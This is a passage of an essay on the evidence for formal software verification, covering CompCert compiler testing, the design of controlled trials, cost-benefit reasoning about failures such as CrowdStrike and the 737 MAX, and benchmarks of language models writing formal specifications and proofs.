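| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues also searched for mistakes in the protocols, the main subject of the proofs, and found none. The proofs were effective for the protocols, but they relied on assumptions about the rest of the system that were sometimes false. *The HACMS program*, an account of a research programme to eliminate bugs that attackers can exploit, also warns that the guarantees may be weaker than users need.

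Compilers provide a fairer comparison between verified and unverified software, because researchers can give them all the same kind of test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, checked whether different compilers translated them correctly, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

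Early versions of CompCert contained errors, but in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, it produced an instruction containing a number too large for a 16-bit field. The developers had left this limit out of their model of the processor because they assumed that the next tool would catch the problem, which it did. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could no longer find translation errors, despite using about six years of processor time to search for them.

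This is probably the best evidence that proof removes implementation errors. CompCert optimises programs less aggressively than some other compilers, which leaves less room for bugs, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. Compilers also suit proof unusually well, because everyone agrees that a translated program must behave like the original. Nobody has an equally exact statement of how a car should behave in a busy street.

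### Ten projects with and ten without

Gleirscher and colleagues judged in 2019 that strong evidence for the effectiveness of formal methods was still scarce. Most of the existing evidence was anecdotal, came from research laboratories or was too old to reflect current tools. They cited Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour's recommendation for a more credible test, which would compare ten projects that use formal methods with ten similar projects that do not.

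Whether 20 projects are enough depends on what the researchers measure. Suppose they count serious accidents, and two of the ordinary projects have one while none of the formal projects do. If formal methods made no difference, the probability that both accidents would fall in the ordinary group is

(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 0.24

A perfect result for formal methods would therefore prove very little. Defect rates are more informative because every project has one. If formal methods made no difference, the probability that all ten formal projects would have lower defect rates than all ten ordinary ones would be about one in 185,000. The researchers would still have to assign projects at random, because otherwise companies might use formal methods where they have their best teams, as Praxis did on CDIS.

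In a trial of proof, the projects that do not use it should still use good conventional methods, because a comparison with careless programming would do little to help a company decide whether to add proof to a process that already works well. Jones and Bonsignour found that combining inspections, automated code analysis and testing could remove up to 99% of defects. They call the inspections and tests "formal", by which they mean a strict procedure rather than mathematics.

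### What the cost of failures can establish

In *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Giovanni Bernardi and colleagues argue that the costs of software failures justify research on formal verification and its use. They cite an estimate that these failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, and they list 16 expensive failures or groups of failures. They chose the examples for teaching and do not present them as a representative sample. Some of the death tolls they give are doubtful, including the six or more deaths they attribute to the Therac-25.

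High costs make prevention more valuable, but they do not show which method of prevention to buy. Let p be the probability of a failure, L its cost and e the share of such failures that verification would prevent but cheaper methods would not. If verification costs C, it pays when

p × L × e > C

Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $100 million. Its expected loss is $1 million. If verification would prevent half of such failures, it seems to be worth $500,000. But if better testing would prevent half of the failures that verification would, the additional benefit of verification is only $250,000. The list of failures shows how large the losses were, but provides little information about how likely failures are or what share of them verification would prevent.

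The value of e can be close to zero even when L is very large. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at a cost that Bernardi and colleagues put at $8 billion. The program tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. A verification tool could have caught this error, and would only have had to prove that the program never reads past the end of a list, but an ordinary check in the code or a better test could also have caught it.

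The Boeing 737 MAX is the most expensive item on the list, at $20 billion, or 42% of the costs given in dollars. Its software performed as designed, so proving that the code matched its design would not have saved any of that money.

Evidence about savings is more relevant, but there is little of it. A European railway project predicted that the benefits of formal methods would be about five times their costs (a ratio of 5.05), a figure not based on measurements of completed projects. Airbus replaced some tests of its flight software with proofs, which reduced the time and cost of checking it, but the company has not published financial figures. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that savings are hard to establish because nobody can measure the cost of a failure that engineers prevented by correcting an error early.

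Costs also depend on where in a project engineers use formal methods. Anthony Hall, who led the CDIS project, argues in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* that they are most effective in the early stages, when engineers work out the requirements, specification and overall design. He does not recommend proving every piece of code. The results from SHOLIS and the questions from the British Aerospace engineer support his view.

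### When AI writes the proofs

Proving code correct has often been too much work to consider. Checking the code for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England with a verification tool took about 200 person-years, according to Finney. Jones and Bonsignour estimated that Windows 7 contained about 32,000 algorithms that could be proved correct. At four proofs a day, one engineer would need 8,000 working days, or about 36 years. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that this estimate treats proof as mainly manual work, although tools had already automated parts of it.

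*Software is infrastructure* suggests that language models, the kind of AI that generates text and code, should make verification vastly cheaper. It also argues that more code will need verification as AI writes more of it.

Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for a program that met each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded in 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automated verification, but in only 27% of those in Lean, where proofs usually need more detail. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved since then, so current success rates are probably higher.

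A proof from a language model can be as trustworthy as one from a person, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Checking can fail, since Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verification tools, but these were a small share of the bugs they found.

Making proofs easier to produce would help most with software that changes often, because each change can require a new proof. If a model could repair the proof overnight, engineers could verify each new version before releasing it. The direct saving in effort would be modest for a project like SHOLIS, where proof took 7% of the total.

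The vericoding benchmark supplied a specification with each task, so it did not test whether models can work out what a program should do. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately. The best model wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of the tasks but succeeded in fewer than 5% of the proofs on its first attempt. Proof was therefore the harder part for those models, but it is unlikely to remain so, because a model can try thousands of proofs and learn from the checker which ones fail. Specifications are harder to improve this way because a checker cannot detect that one leaves out something people want.

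Sorting a list shows how easily this happens. A natural specification is that no item in the output may be larger than the one after it:

i < j → output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a model could prove it correct in seconds. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but they would be less likely to notice a missing requirement about pilots' reactions or a battery change. A model that writes the specification, the program and the proof could make the same omission in all three.

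Errors in specifications and false premises are therefore probably now the main limit wherever models can already produce the proofs, although nobody has yet shown this by counting failures in real systems. Automation could make some of these errors harder to find. In ten of the 32 cases in the SHOLIS table, the proof technically worked, but the engineer noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour or left a result open. They noticed because they had to understand the specification in detail to write the proof. If a model writes the proof, somebody still has to read the specification that closely to catch such errors.
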